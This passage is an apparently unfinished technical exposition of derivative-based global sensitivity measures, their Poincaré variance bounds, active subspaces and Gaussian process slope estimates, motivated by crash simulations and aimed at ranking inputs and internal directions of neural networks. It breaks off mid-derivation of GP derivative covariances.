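# Derivative-based global sensitivity measures from Gaussian process surrogates, applied to neural networks

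## Background on sensitivity analysis, Gaussian processes and neural networks

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input of a function affects its output. Engineers, climate modellers and biologists apply it to computer simulations with many inputs. A single run may take hours, so they have to work out which inputs matter from only a few runs. Derivative-based global sensitivity measures (DGSMs) score an input by the squared slope of the output along that input, averaged over the whole range of inputs. Many simulators return only the output value and not its slope, so engineers fit a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, to the runs they have and compute the slopes from it.

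Car safety is a typical case. A crash simulation takes a design, including the thicknesses of sheet-metal parts, and returns quantities such as how far the side of the car caves in. Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CarCrashNet*, a public dataset of simulated crashes, note that changing sheet thickness by millimetres can affect intrusion, deceleration and energy absorption. For a pickup truck, they varied the thickness of 78 groups of parts but controlled all 78 with two scaling factors, so the simulation had only three inputs, including impact speed. This keeps the problem small, but requires deciding in advance which thicknesses vary together.

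*Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one crash simulation of a full-scale industrial vehicle takes 10 to 15 hours on a computing cluster. Its own study, with eight inputs, used a reduced model that takes about 15 minutes. *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (Belakaria, Letham and colleagues, 2024) uses few enough runs to suit slow simulations, with five random starting runs and 30 more that an algorithm picks one at a time. In one of its problems, the inputs are five thicknesses of frontal reinforcement and the outputs are the car's weight and acceleration. At 10 to 15 hours a run, 35 runs would take roughly 15 to 22 days. Belakaria and colleagues used test functions that are fast stand-ins for such simulations, so they could compute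 the true sensitivities numerically and check the estimates.

A neural network is also a function with many inputs. An image classifier takes the brightness of thousands of pixels and returns a score for each label, and a language model takes a text and returns a probability for each possible next word. We want to know which pixels, words, or intermediate quantities in the network most affect the output. Engineers ask the same kind of question about their models, but a network has far more inputs and usually takes only a fraction of a second to evaluate.

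### Local and global sensitivity

The quickest way to find out what an input does is to nudge it. Local sensitivity analysis picks one design, the nominal point, and measures the slope of the output along each input there. The trouble, as Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, point out, is that the answer changes with the nominal point. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5x_2^2,$$

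with both inputs between −1 and 1. At the centre of the square the slope along $x_1$ is 1 and the slope along $x_2$ is 0, so a local analysis would discard $x_2$. Yet moving $x_2$ from the centre to either end of its range raises the output by 5, while $x_1$ can shift the output by at most 2 from one end to the other. At $x_2 = 1$ the slope along $x_2$ is 10.

Global sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the output over the whole range of inputs, while the other inputs also vary. It requires an input distribution, which sets the weight of each combination of inputs in the average. For the sheet thickness of a car part, this distribution might be uniform between the thinnest and thickest sheets available.

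The usual yardstick is the total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves a given input, alone or in interaction with others. Do, Ajenifuja and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Gaussian Processes*, write it for independent inputs as

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(f \mid x_{\sim i}\right)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

where $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all inputs except $x_i$. In words: hold every other input fixed, let $x_i$ vary, and note the variance of the output. Average that variance over all settings of the other inputs, then divide by the total variance. In the example above, with both inputs uniform, the index is about 0.13 for $x_1$ and 0.87 for $x_2$, the reverse of the local verdict. The result also depends on the input distribution. If $x_2$ may range only between −0.1 and 0.1, its share drops below a tenth of one per cent.

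An input's total index includes the variance from its interactions with other inputs. For $f = x_1 x_2$ on the same square, the average output is zero whatever the value of $x_1$, so knowing $x_1$ alone does not help to predict the output. The same holds for $x_2$. All of the variance comes from their interaction, so each input has a total index of 1, and the indices add up to 2.

Estimating the index takes many runs because its numerator is an average of squared differences. To estimate the numerator, one draws a random design and runs the simulator, redraws $x_i$ alone and runs it again, then averages half the squared difference between the two outputs over many designs. A single pair of runs gives a poor estimate, and every input needs its own set of second runs. Do and colleagues count $2N + Nd$ runs for $d$ inputs and $N$ sampled designs in a standard scheme that also gives the share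 of variance each input explains by itself. $N$ can be a few thousand. With five thicknesses and $N = 2000$, that makes 14,000 runs, or about 16 years at ten hours each if they run one after another. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret, 2016) gives the typical requirement as thousands to hundreds of thousands of samples.

Engineers therefore fit a surrogate, a fast approximating function, to a limited number of simulator runs and study it in place of the simulator. Even many evaluations of the surrogate take little computation, so the averaging is no longer the obstacle, but the surrogate's own error remains. According to Do and colleagues, a GP surrogate for this purpose needs between a few and several hundred runs.

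### Gaussian process regression

A GP begins with a prior, a description of which functions are plausible before anyone has run the simulator. Under the prior, the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Two ingredients fix it completely. The mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected value at each point, and users often set it to zero. The kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

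$$k(x, x') = \sigma_f^2\, e^{-r^2/2}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{x_i - x'_i}{\ell_i}\right)^2,$$

in which $\sigma_f^2$ is the prior variance of the function, $\ell_i$ is the length-scale of input $i$, and $r$ is the distance between the two points when each input is measured in units of its own length-scale.

The length-scale sets how far one must move along an input before the function's values become nearly uncorrelated. With this kernel, two points one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at three length-scales it is 0.01. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) note in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* that a function of one input drawn from such a GP, with mean zero, crosses zero upward once every $2\pi\ell$ on average, or about every six length-scales. The function therefore changes slowly along an input with a long length-scale. Users seldom know the length-scales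 beforehand, so they usually pick the values that make the observed outputs most probable.

The next step is to condition the GP on data. Suppose the simulator has returned outputs $Y$ at the points $X$, and one wants its value at a new point $x_*$. Under the prior, $Y$ and the unknown value form one jointly normal vector. The standard rule for conditioning a normal vector on some of its entries then gives a normal distribution for the unknown value, the posterior, with mean and variance

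$$\mu(x_*) = m(x_*) + k_*^{\top}\left(K + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1}\left(Y - m_X\right),$$

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top}\left(K + \eta^2 I\right)^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $k_*$ lists the covariances between the new point and each observed point, $K$ holds the covariances among the observed points, $\eta^2$ is the variance of the observation noise, and $m_X$ is the prior mean at the observed points.

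In the first formula, $Y - m_X$ is the difference between each output and its prior expectation. The vector $k_*$ gives more weight to observations near $x_*$. The inverse matrix keeps two runs at almost the same design from counting twice, since they carry almost the same information. It also gives less weight to noisy observations through $\eta^2$. If the simulator is deterministic, $\eta^2$ is zero and the posterior mean passes exactly through the data. Far from all the data, $k_*$ shrinks to zero and the posterior mean returns to the prior mean.

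The variance formula subtracts the variance explained by the observations from the prior variance at $x_*$. Once the kernel's parameters are fixed, the result depends on the inputs chosen for the runs but not on the outputs $Y$, so one can calculate how much a further run would reduce the uncertainty before doing it.

A single observation illustrates both formulas. Let the prior have mean 0 and variance 1, and let one noiseless run return the value 2. One length-scale away, the posterior mean is 1.21 and the variance is 0.63. Three length-scales away, they are 0.02 and 0.9999, so the run provides practically no information there. A GP therefore predicts poorly when there are many inputs with short length-scales and few runs, because most of the input space is far from any run. Adding runs makes the inverse harder to compute. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of runs,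 and Do and colleagues describe the computation as slow beyond a few thousand data points without approximations.

Two assumptions in the kernel matter for what follows. The first is stationarity. Rasmussen and Williams define a stationary kernel as one that depends only on the difference $x - x'$, so shifting both points by the same amount leaves their covariance unchanged. The squared exponential kernel is stationary and has one length-scale per input that applies everywhere, so functions drawn from the prior tend to vary at a similar rate in every region. This prior poorly suits a function that is flat over half of its input range and wiggles rapidly over the other half. A length-scale short enough for the wiggles leaves the GP needlessly uncertain on the flat part, and a longer one smooths the wiggles away.

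The other assumption is smoothness. For a stationary kernel, the shape near zero distance determines how many times the GP is differentiable. The squared exponential kernel is at the smooth extreme, with derivatives of every order. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Process Regression* describes the method as nearly unbeatable when the relation between inputs and output is relatively smooth and the noise is relatively low, and says it sometimes does well even when these conditions don't hold.

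### Neural networks and their gradients

A neural network computes its output in layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector of numbers by a matrix of weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The vector a layer computes for a given input to the network is called the activation at that layer.

Most language models are transformers, a design that first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. From there on, every token position has a running activation vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output:

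$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + g^{(l)}.$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the residual stream before layer $l$, and $g^{(l)}$ is what the layer computes from the streams at this position and others. Because layers add to the stream instead of overwriting it, a quantity that an early layer writes can still be present many layers later. This makes the residual stream a natural place to look for quantities that drive the output.

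The main difference between neural networks and crash simulators is that backpropagation computes a network's slopes exactly, up to rounding, in two passes. The forward pass evaluates the network and stores the activations. The backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the output to the input. At each layer, it multiplies the slope of the output with respect to that layer's activation by the layer's derivative, which gives the slope with respect to the previous activation. Training uses this procedure to obtain slopes with respect to the weights. Sensitivity analysis keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the input, and the same backward pass also gives the slopes with respect to every intermediate activation.

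Mathematicians call the same procedure the reverse or adjoint mode of algorithmic differentiation. According to Kucherenko and Iooss, computing all the slopes together this way takes at most four to six times the computation of evaluating the function once, however many inputs there are. Nudging the inputs one by one takes $d + 1$ evaluations, which is 150,529 for a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three numbers per pixel. Engineers can also use the reverse mode if their simulator's code supports it, and GP surrogates are for the cases where it does not.

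Defining an input also takes more care in a network, where it can be an input feature or an internal direction. Input features are the pieces of data given to the network, such as pixels or tokens. A pixel is much like the thickness of a car part, in that it is a number with a known range. A token is discrete, so a slope "with respect to a token" is really a slope with respect to the vector that the network looks up for it. An internal direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations. Moving the activation $h$ to $h + tv$ changes the output, and the slope of the output at $t = 0$ is the dot product of $v$ and the gradient with respect to $h$, which takes almost no extra computation after the backward pass. Much research on the internals of networks looks for meaningful quantities, such as whether a text is in French, in directions that mix many coordinates of the activation. An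 engineer knows from the start which parts a car has and how thick they can be, but these directions come without labels or known ranges.

Engineers adopted GPs because their simulations took a long time to run and did not provide gradients. With access to a neural network's weights, a run is usually fast and backpropagation gives exact gradients, so a GP is only worth using if it provides something that backpropagation does not. Can DGSMs from a GP surrogate usefully rank the input features or internal directions that drive a network's output? Where in a deep network do the GP's assumptions of smoothness and stationarity fail?

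## Ranking inputs and directions by their average squared slope

Averaging slopes over many designs removes the dependence on a nominal point. Several averages are possible, and they can rank the same inputs differently.

### From elementary effects to DGSMs

Max Morris proposed an early version in 1991 for simulations with many inputs. He rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and laid a grid of equally spaced levels over it. Starting from a random grid point, one moves a single input by a step $\Delta$ and divides the change in output by the step:

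$$EE_i(x) = \frac{f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \Delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

Morris called this an elementary effect. The step is large. On a four-level grid, for example, it can be two-thirds of the input's range. Each starting point needs one run plus one more per input, so $R$ starting points take $R(d+1)$ runs. Morris then computed the mean and standard deviation of each input's elementary effects. A large mean indicates that the input has a strong overall influence, and a large standard deviation indicates that its effect is nonlinear or depends on the other inputs.

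The trouble with the mean is that positive and negative effects cancel. In 2007 Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli therefore averaged the absolute values instead.

If the step shrinks towards zero, the elementary effect becomes the partial derivative, and the average over a grid becomes an average over the input distribution. This gives three derivative-based measures:

$$\text{raw: } \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \text{absolute: } \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{squared: } \nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

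In the earlier example $f = x_1 + 5x_2^2$, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1, the slope along $x_2$ is $10x_2$. The negative slopes on the left half of the range cancel the positive slopes on the right half, so the raw measure for $x_2$ is zero, even though $x_2$ accounts for 87% of the variance. For an independent uniform input, the raw measure is the average difference between the outputs at the two ends of the range, divided by the width of the range, so it does not depend on how the output varies in between. The absolute measure for $x_2$ is 5 and the squared measure is 33.3, while $x_1$ scores 1 on all three.

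The squared measure gives more weight to steep regions than the absolute measure does. For an input with slope 1 everywhere, both measures equal 1. If another input has slope 5 over a tenth of its range and slope 0 elsewhere, its absolute measure is 0.5 and its squared measure is 2.5. The two measures therefore rank these inputs in opposite orders.

According to Kucherenko and Iooss, Ilya Sobol and Gershman introduced a normalised integral of partial derivatives as a sensitivity measure in 1995. Kucherenko and three colleagues coined the name DGSM in 2009, presented the measures as a generalisation of Morris's method, and found a link to Sobol indices in numerical tests. The same year, Sobol and Kucherenko proved such a link for the squared measure with uniform and normal inputs. The squared measure has since become standard, and "DGSM" without a qualifier refers to it from here on.

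### How the average squared slope limits the variance

If a function is nearly flat almost everywhere and has no steep places, it cannot vary much. The Poincaré inequality makes this precise. For a function $u$ on the interval from 0 to 1 whose average is zero,

$$\int_0^1 u(x)^2\,dx \;\le\; \frac{1}{\pi^2}\int_0^1 u'(x)^2\,dx.$$

One way to see this is to write $u$ as a sum of cosine waves,

$$u(x) = \sum_{k \ge 1} a_k \sqrt{2}\cos(k\pi x),$$

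where $k$ is the number of half-waves that fit into the interval. Products of different waves average to zero, so the left side of the inequality is $\sum a_k^2$. Differentiating multiplies wave $k$ by $k\pi$ and turns the cosines into sines, whose products also average to zero. The integral of the squared slope is therefore $\sum k^2\pi^2 a_k^2$. Since $k$ is at least 1, each term is at least $\pi^2$ times the matching term on the left. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if $u$ is a single half-wave.

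To apply this to a function of many inputs, fix every input except $x_i$ and subtract the average of $f$ over $x_i$. What remains is a function of $x_i$ alone with average zero. Its mean square is the variance of the output along that line, and its slope is the slope of $f$, because the average we subtracted doesn't depend on $x_i$. So along every such line, the variance is at most the mean squared slope divided by $\pi^2$. Now average over the settings of the other inputs. The variances average to the numerator of the total Sobol index, and the squared slopes average to the DGSM. Dividing by the variance of the output gives, for independent inputs uniform on [0, 1],

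$$S_i^T \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

If the input is uniform between $a$ and $b$ instead, the right side picks up a factor of $(b-a)^2$. For a normal input with variance $\sigma^2$, the bound is

$$S_i^T \le \frac{\sigma^2 \nu_i}{\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

and it is exact when the function is linear in that input. For a uniform input, the bound overshoots a linear function by a factor of $12/\pi^2$, or 1.22, because a straight line is not quite a half-wave.

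In the normal case there is also a lower bound, which uses the raw measure. If we measure a normal input from its mean, a result that Kucherenko and Iooss report becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \le S_i^T.$$

The upper bound uses the mean of the squared slope, while the lower bound uses the square of the mean slope. These differ by the variance of the slope, so the bounds are close together if the slope is nearly the same everywhere and far apart if it varies widely.

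Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2013), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests*, extended the upper bound to a broad class of continuous distributions, each with its own constant in place of $\sigma^2$. Some distributions have no finite constant. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, give the example of an input that is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can equal 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, rising only in the gap, where the input never falls. Its DGSM is zero, although its output has a variance of one quarter. A step function causes the same problem on a single interval, because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The bound therefore requires an input distribution without gaps and a function without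 jumps.

### Screening and ranking

When these conditions hold, a small DGSM proves that an input is unimportant. Engineers can therefore use DGSMs for screening, which means finding inputs they can fix at some value. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss suggest discarding an input if the bound on its total index is below, say, 5%, which avoids estimating the index itself. The method also extends to pairs of inputs, because the average squared mixed second derivative bounds the variance from their interaction.

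A DGSM estimated from a finite sample may be too low. Kucherenko and Iooss computed the bounds for a polynomial with four inputs, using between 20 and 500 sampled points. The estimated bounds fell below the true indices only with fewer than 30 points. Functions with narrow steep regions need many more points. Suppose the output depends on one input and climbs from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of the input's range. The slope there is 1,000, and averaging its square over the whole range gives a true DGSM of 1,000. But 100 random points will all miss the steep part about 90% of the time, and the estimated DGSM is then zero even though the input explains all of the variance.

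A large DGSM does not imply that an input contributes much to the output variance, because the inequality gives only an upper bound on the total Sobol index. When the inputs are independent, that index never exceeds 1, but the bound can, and then it provides no information.

Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(20\pi x_2),$$

with both inputs uniform on [0, 1]. Along $x_1$ the output climbs steadily from one end of the range to the other. Along $x_2$ it ripples through ten full waves but never moves more than 0.1 from its average. The slope along $x_1$ is always 1. The slope along $x_2$ is $2\pi\cos(20\pi x_2)$, and the average of its square is $2\pi^2$, or about 19.7. The variance is $1/12$ from $x_1$ and $0.01/2 = 0.005$ from $x_2$, which makes 0.0883 in total.

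| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DGSM | 1 | 0 |
| Absolute DGSM | 1 | 4 |
| Squared DGSM | 1 | 19.7 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Upper bound on the total index | 1.15 | 22.6 |

The DGSM ranks $x_2$ far ahead of $x_1$, although $x_2$ has a much smaller total index. The bound for $x_2$ is 400 times its true index, and the bound for $x_1$ is above 1, so it is uninformative too. The raw measure gives the right order here only because the ripples cancel. It would also give zero to an input with a large symmetric effect, as the earlier example showed.

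The cosine sum shows where the factor of 400 comes from. The variance adds up the squared sizes of the waves, while the DGSM multiplies each squared size by $k^2\pi^2$ before adding, so a ripple with 20 half-waves counts 400 times as much as a single half-wave of the same variance. *Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this sum. Each input distribution has its own basis functions, which oscillate more and more, and the multiplier for each function is an eigenvalue that grows with the number of oscillations.

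Three waves are enough to reverse the ranking. With $n$ full waves of the same height, the DGSM of $x_2$ is about $0.197n^2$, which first exceeds 1 at $n = 3$. The total Sobol index of $x_2$ remains 0.06 for any whole number of waves.

Morris's method does better in this example because its steps are large. The output can change by at most 0.2 along $x_2$, so with a step of two-thirds of the range, no elementary effect of $x_2$ can be larger than 0.3 in size. On a grid of four levels, these effects all equal −0.13, compared with 1 for $x_1$. Kucherenko and Iooss consider it a drawback that Morris's method can't correctly account for features much smaller than the step, but overlooking such features can be an advantage if one wants to know about variance.

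Kucherenko and Iooss expect DGSMs and total indices to give similar rankings only for linear or nearly linear models. A result in their survey helps explain why. If the size of the slope along a uniform input on [0, 1] always lies between $c$ and $C$, then the total index lies between $c^2/(12\,\mathrm{Var}(f))$ and $C^2/(12\,\mathrm{Var}(f))$. When the size of the slope hardly varies, these limits are close together and the total index is nearly proportional to the DGSM.

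Rankings can also agree for functions that are far from linear, if all inputs act in a similar way. Kucherenko and Iooss tested a product of eight V-shaped functions, one for each input, with different strengths. The bound was about 4.9 times the true index for every input, so it ranked them correctly. It was still poor for screening, because the rule would have kept the third and fourth inputs. Their true indices were 0.034 and 0.011, both under the 5% threshold, but their bounds were 0.167 and 0.051.

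Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2026), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, write that DGSMs are common for screening but "cannot be used to rank inputs". This is right if the aim is to rank inputs by their share of the variance. But Constantine and Diaz (2015), in *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, point out that derivative-based measures describe the average response to small perturbations, and that the right choice of measure depends on the application. In the sine example, suppose each input has a small random error with standard deviation 0.001. The error in $x_1$ shifts the output by about 0.001, and the error in $x_2$ shifts it by about 0.0044. So $x_2$ is the more important input for manufacturing tolerances, while $x_1$ is the one to determine first when both could be anywhere in their range.

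### What weighted inequalities improve

The standard bound treats a slope at the edge of the range like a slope in the middle. One can tighten it by multiplying the squared slope by a weight $w_i(x_i)$ before averaging. For a uniform input on [0, 1], the weight $x_i(1-x_i)/2$ gives

$$S_i^T \le \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i(1-x_i)}{2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

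which is exact when the function is linear in $x_i$. In the sine example, this lowers the bound for $x_1$ from 1.15 to its true index of 0.94. The bound for $x_2$ only falls from 22.6 to 18.6, which is still useless.

This weight was already in Kucherenko and Iooss's survey. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024) develop the general case in *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis*. For any effect that only rises or only falls along an input, there is a weight that makes the bound exact. Since the true effect is usually unknown, they estimate it from a sample and build the weight from the estimate. Suitable weights also give bounds for some heavy-tailed distributions, for which the unweighted inequality has no finite constant.

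The new bounds were tested on a standard flood model with eight inputs, including the river's flow rate and the height of a dyke, using 150 sampled points. They were close to the true total indices for the most influential inputs, except dyke height. The bound for dyke height was loose because the yearly cost of the dyke does not simply rise or fall with its height. The sine example fails for the same reason, since no weight of this kind can match an effect that keeps changing direction.

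Another approach uses gradients to estimate the total index instead of bounding it. In the cosine sum, dividing the size of each wave in the slope by that wave's $k\pi$ gives its size in the function itself. Adding up the squares of these sizes gives the variance, without the extra weight on fast waves. Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues generalise this to many input distributions and combine function values with gradients in the fit. They prove that, under mild conditions, only one set of basis functions is orthogonal and also has orthogonal derivatives, as the method requires.

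Heredia and colleagues used the same kind of expansion on the flood model and got a good estimate for dyke height, where the bound had failed, even though they kept only the first two basis functions for the input under study. Those two would not be enough for the sine example, where they capture less than 1% of the variance due to $x_2$. The expansion has to include basis functions that oscillate as fast as the function does, and the number of combinations of basis functions grows quickly with the number of inputs. Gradients therefore contain much more information about variance than the DGSM retains, but extracting it takes more work than averaging their squares.

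### From inputs to directions

So far each input has had its own score. But a function may depend on a combination of inputs, such as their sum, and no list of scores for single inputs can reveal that. The gradient matrix can. It is the average outer product of the gradient with itself:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f\,\nabla f^{\top}\right], \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right].$$

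The diagonal entries of $C$ are the DGSMs of the inputs. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the slopes along two inputs tend to have the same sign, and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. For any unit vector $v$, the slope of $f$ along $v$ is $v^{\top}\nabla f$, and its average square is $v^{\top}Cv$. This is the DGSM of the direction $v$, so $C$ gives the DGSM of every direction as well as every input. Machine-learning researchers call the version of $C$ computed from a sample the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

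The unit eigenvectors $w_1, w_2, \dots$ of $C$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, show which directions matter most. The average squared slope is largest along $w_1$, where it equals $\lambda_1$. Among the directions at right angles to $w_1$, it is largest along $w_2$, and so on. If an eigenvalue is zero, the function doesn't change along that eigenvector.

Take $f = g(x_1 + x_2)$ for some smooth function $g$ of one variable. Both partial derivatives equal $g'(x_1 + x_2)$. Writing $c$ for the average of its square, the gradient matrix is

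$$C = c\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both inputs have a DGSM of $c$, so they rank equally. The eigenvalues are $2c$ for the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 0 for the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the output varies only along the first direction. The DGSMs alone don't show this. Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

The diagonal alone cannot show this. Constantine and Diaz consider $f = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Its DGSMs are both $1/3$, the same as those of $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{3}$. But the off-diagonal entries for $f$ are zero and both eigenvalues are $1/3$, so every direction is equally important.

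Constantine and Diaz define the active subspace as the span of the first $n$ eigenvectors, provided that there is a gap between $\lambda_n$ and $\lambda_{n+1}$. If the eigenvalues after the gap are small, then $f$ is close to a function of only $n$ combinations of the inputs, and one can fit a surrogate to those combinations instead of all the inputs. The gap also determines how well one can find the subspace from a sample. Constantine and Diaz give a limit on the error in the estimated subspace,

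$$\varepsilon \le \frac{4\lambda_1\delta}{\lambda_n - \lambda_{n+1}},$$

where $\delta$ is the relative error allowed in the eigenvalues. The smaller the gap, the more accurate the eigenvalues have to be, and without a gap the limit is infinite. The usual rule is therefore to choose $n$ at the largest gap.

A direction such as "three parts cloud parameter and two parts radiation parameter", to borrow their example from climate modelling, may be hard to act on. Constantine and Diaz propose activity scores to get back to the original inputs:

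$$\alpha_i(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j w_{i,j}^2,$$

where $w_{i,j}$ is the component of eigenvector $w_j$ along input $i$. An input scores highly if it has a large component in directions with large eigenvalues. If the sum includes all the eigenvectors, the activity score is exactly the DGSM. With fewer eigenvectors it can only be smaller, since every term is positive or zero. An activity score is thus the part of an input's DGSM that lies in the active subspace.

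Without a gap, the scores are arbitrary. For $f = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$ and $n = 1$, Constantine and Diaz obtain $1/3$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, although the function is symmetric in the two inputs. Software that returned the eigenvectors in the other order would swap the two scores.

Even with a clear gap, activity scores can reorder the less important inputs. Constantine and Diaz computed several measures for a formula with seven inputs that gives the cycle time of a piston. They describe the rankings as consistent, and all the measures do put the piston's surface area first and the initial gas volume second. The next two inputs change places:

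| Input | Total Sobol index | DGSM | Activity score ($n = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area | 0.599 | 0.0449 | 0.0437 |
| Initial gas volume | 0.353 | 0.0265 | 0.0231 |
| Spring coefficient | 0.067 | 0.0040 | 0.0007 |
| Piston weight | 0.051 | 0.0032 | 0.0018 |

Most of the spring coefficient's effect lies outside the first eigenvector, so a score based on that eigenvector alone leaves it out.

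The variance bound carries over to activity scores. For independent inputs uniform between −1 and 1, it reads

$$S_i^T \le \frac{4}{\pi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}\left(\alpha_i(n) + \lambda_{n+1}\right).$$

Constantine and Diaz incorrectly print the constant as $1/(4\pi^2)$. For $f = x_1$, the total index is 1 and the variance is $1/3$, so their bound would put the index below 0.08. The factor of 4 belongs in the numerator because the range has width 2. The bound has the same weakness as the original one. A ripple that adds little to the variance can still produce a large eigenvalue and tilt the active subspace towards the ripple's direction.

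### Units, coordinates and correlated inputs

A slope is a change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the input's unit. If an engineer measures sheet thickness in centimetres instead of millimetres, a one-unit change is ten times larger, so the slope is ten times larger and the DGSM is 100 times larger. The total Sobol index stays the same, and so does the variance bound, because its factor $(b-a)^2$ becomes 100 times smaller.

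Comparing the DGSMs of a thickness in millimetres and a speed in metres per second is therefore meaningless until both inputs are on a common scale. The usual solution is to rescale each input to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1. This removes the units but makes the result depend on the chosen range. In the piston example, the ambient temperature varies only between 290 and 296 kelvin, and its total index is zero to four decimal places. If the range were ten times as wide, the rescaled slope at any given temperature would be ten times as large. For this reason, Constantine and Diaz stress that the ranges are part of the model's definition.

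Eigenvectors are even more sensitive to units than single scores. In the earlier example, $f = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2$, measuring $x_2$ in units ten times larger raises its DGSM from $1/3$ to $33.3$, and the eigenvalues, which were equal, now differ by a factor of 100. The function had no preferred direction, but it now appears to have a one-dimensional active subspace along $x_2$. Interpreting a gap in the eigenvalues therefore requires a reason to treat unit steps along different inputs as comparable.

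Stretching the scale unevenly can do worse damage. Converting inputs to percentiles puts them on a common scale, but it can make their DGSMs infinite and therefore useless. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two independent standard normal inputs. Each DGSM is 1, and the bound is $1/2$, which equals the total index of each input. Replacing each input by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, leaves the output's distribution and the total indices unchanged. But in the tails of the normal distribution, a tiny change in percentile is a large change in the input, so the slope grows without limit near 0 and 1 and both DGSMs become infinite.

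All the bounds above also assume that the inputs are independent. When inputs are correlated, a DGSM of zero no longer implies that an input is uninformative about the output. For example, let $f = x_1$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The DGSM of $x_2$ is zero because changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed has no effect on $f$, but $x_2$ alone still predicts 81% of the variance of the output.

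Shares of variance become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with correlation $\rho$, each input alone explains a share of $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance. These shares add up to $1+\rho$, so the interaction's share must be $-\rho$, which is negative if the correlation is positive. *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* (2018) gives an example with the same values. Each input's total index, computed with the other input held fixed, is $(1-\rho)/2$. At a correlation of 0.9, each input explains 95% of the variance by itself but has a total index of 5%.

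A step in the proof of the bound also fails when the inputs are correlated. With the other inputs fixed, $x_i$ no longer follows its overall distribution, so the constant for that distribution may not apply. The values that $x_i$ can still take may even fall into separate intervals, in which case no finite constant exists.

Heredia (2026), in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions*, avoids this problem by grouping correlated inputs into mutually independent blocks. The bound then applies to a whole block and replaces the single squared slope with the squared length of the gradient over the block's inputs, which can be weighted. In a test on the flood model, Heredia grouped the eight inputs into three correlated pairs and two single inputs, and estimated the bounds from 80 sampled points. With Gaussian copula dependence within the pairs, the weighted bounds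 were tighter than the unweighted ones for every block and close to the true indices except, again, for the effect of dyke height on cost. An engineer can use such a bound to discard both inputs of a correlated pair, but not to decide which of the two matters more.

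## Estimating slopes from a Gaussian process

A GP fitted to a simulator's outputs gives an estimate of the slope at every point, along with the uncertainty of that estimate.

### Why the derivative of a GP is a GP

Start with a function of one input and the difference quotient

$$\frac{f(x+h) - f(x)}{h}.$$

Under the GP, $f(x+h)$ and $f(x)$ are jointly normal, so the difference quotient $(f(x+h)-f(x))/h$, a weighted sum of the two, is normal. Likewise, the quotients and function values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. If the kernel is smooth enough, the quotients converge to slopes as $h$ shrinks, and the limit of jointly normal variables is jointly normal. The slopes at any finite set of points are therefore jointly normal, so the derivative is also a GP.

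The quotient also gives the covariances. Its covariance with the value at another point $x'$ is $[k(x+h, x') - k(x, x')]/h$, which becomes a derivative of the kernel. Taking a quotient at $x'$ as well gives a second derivative:

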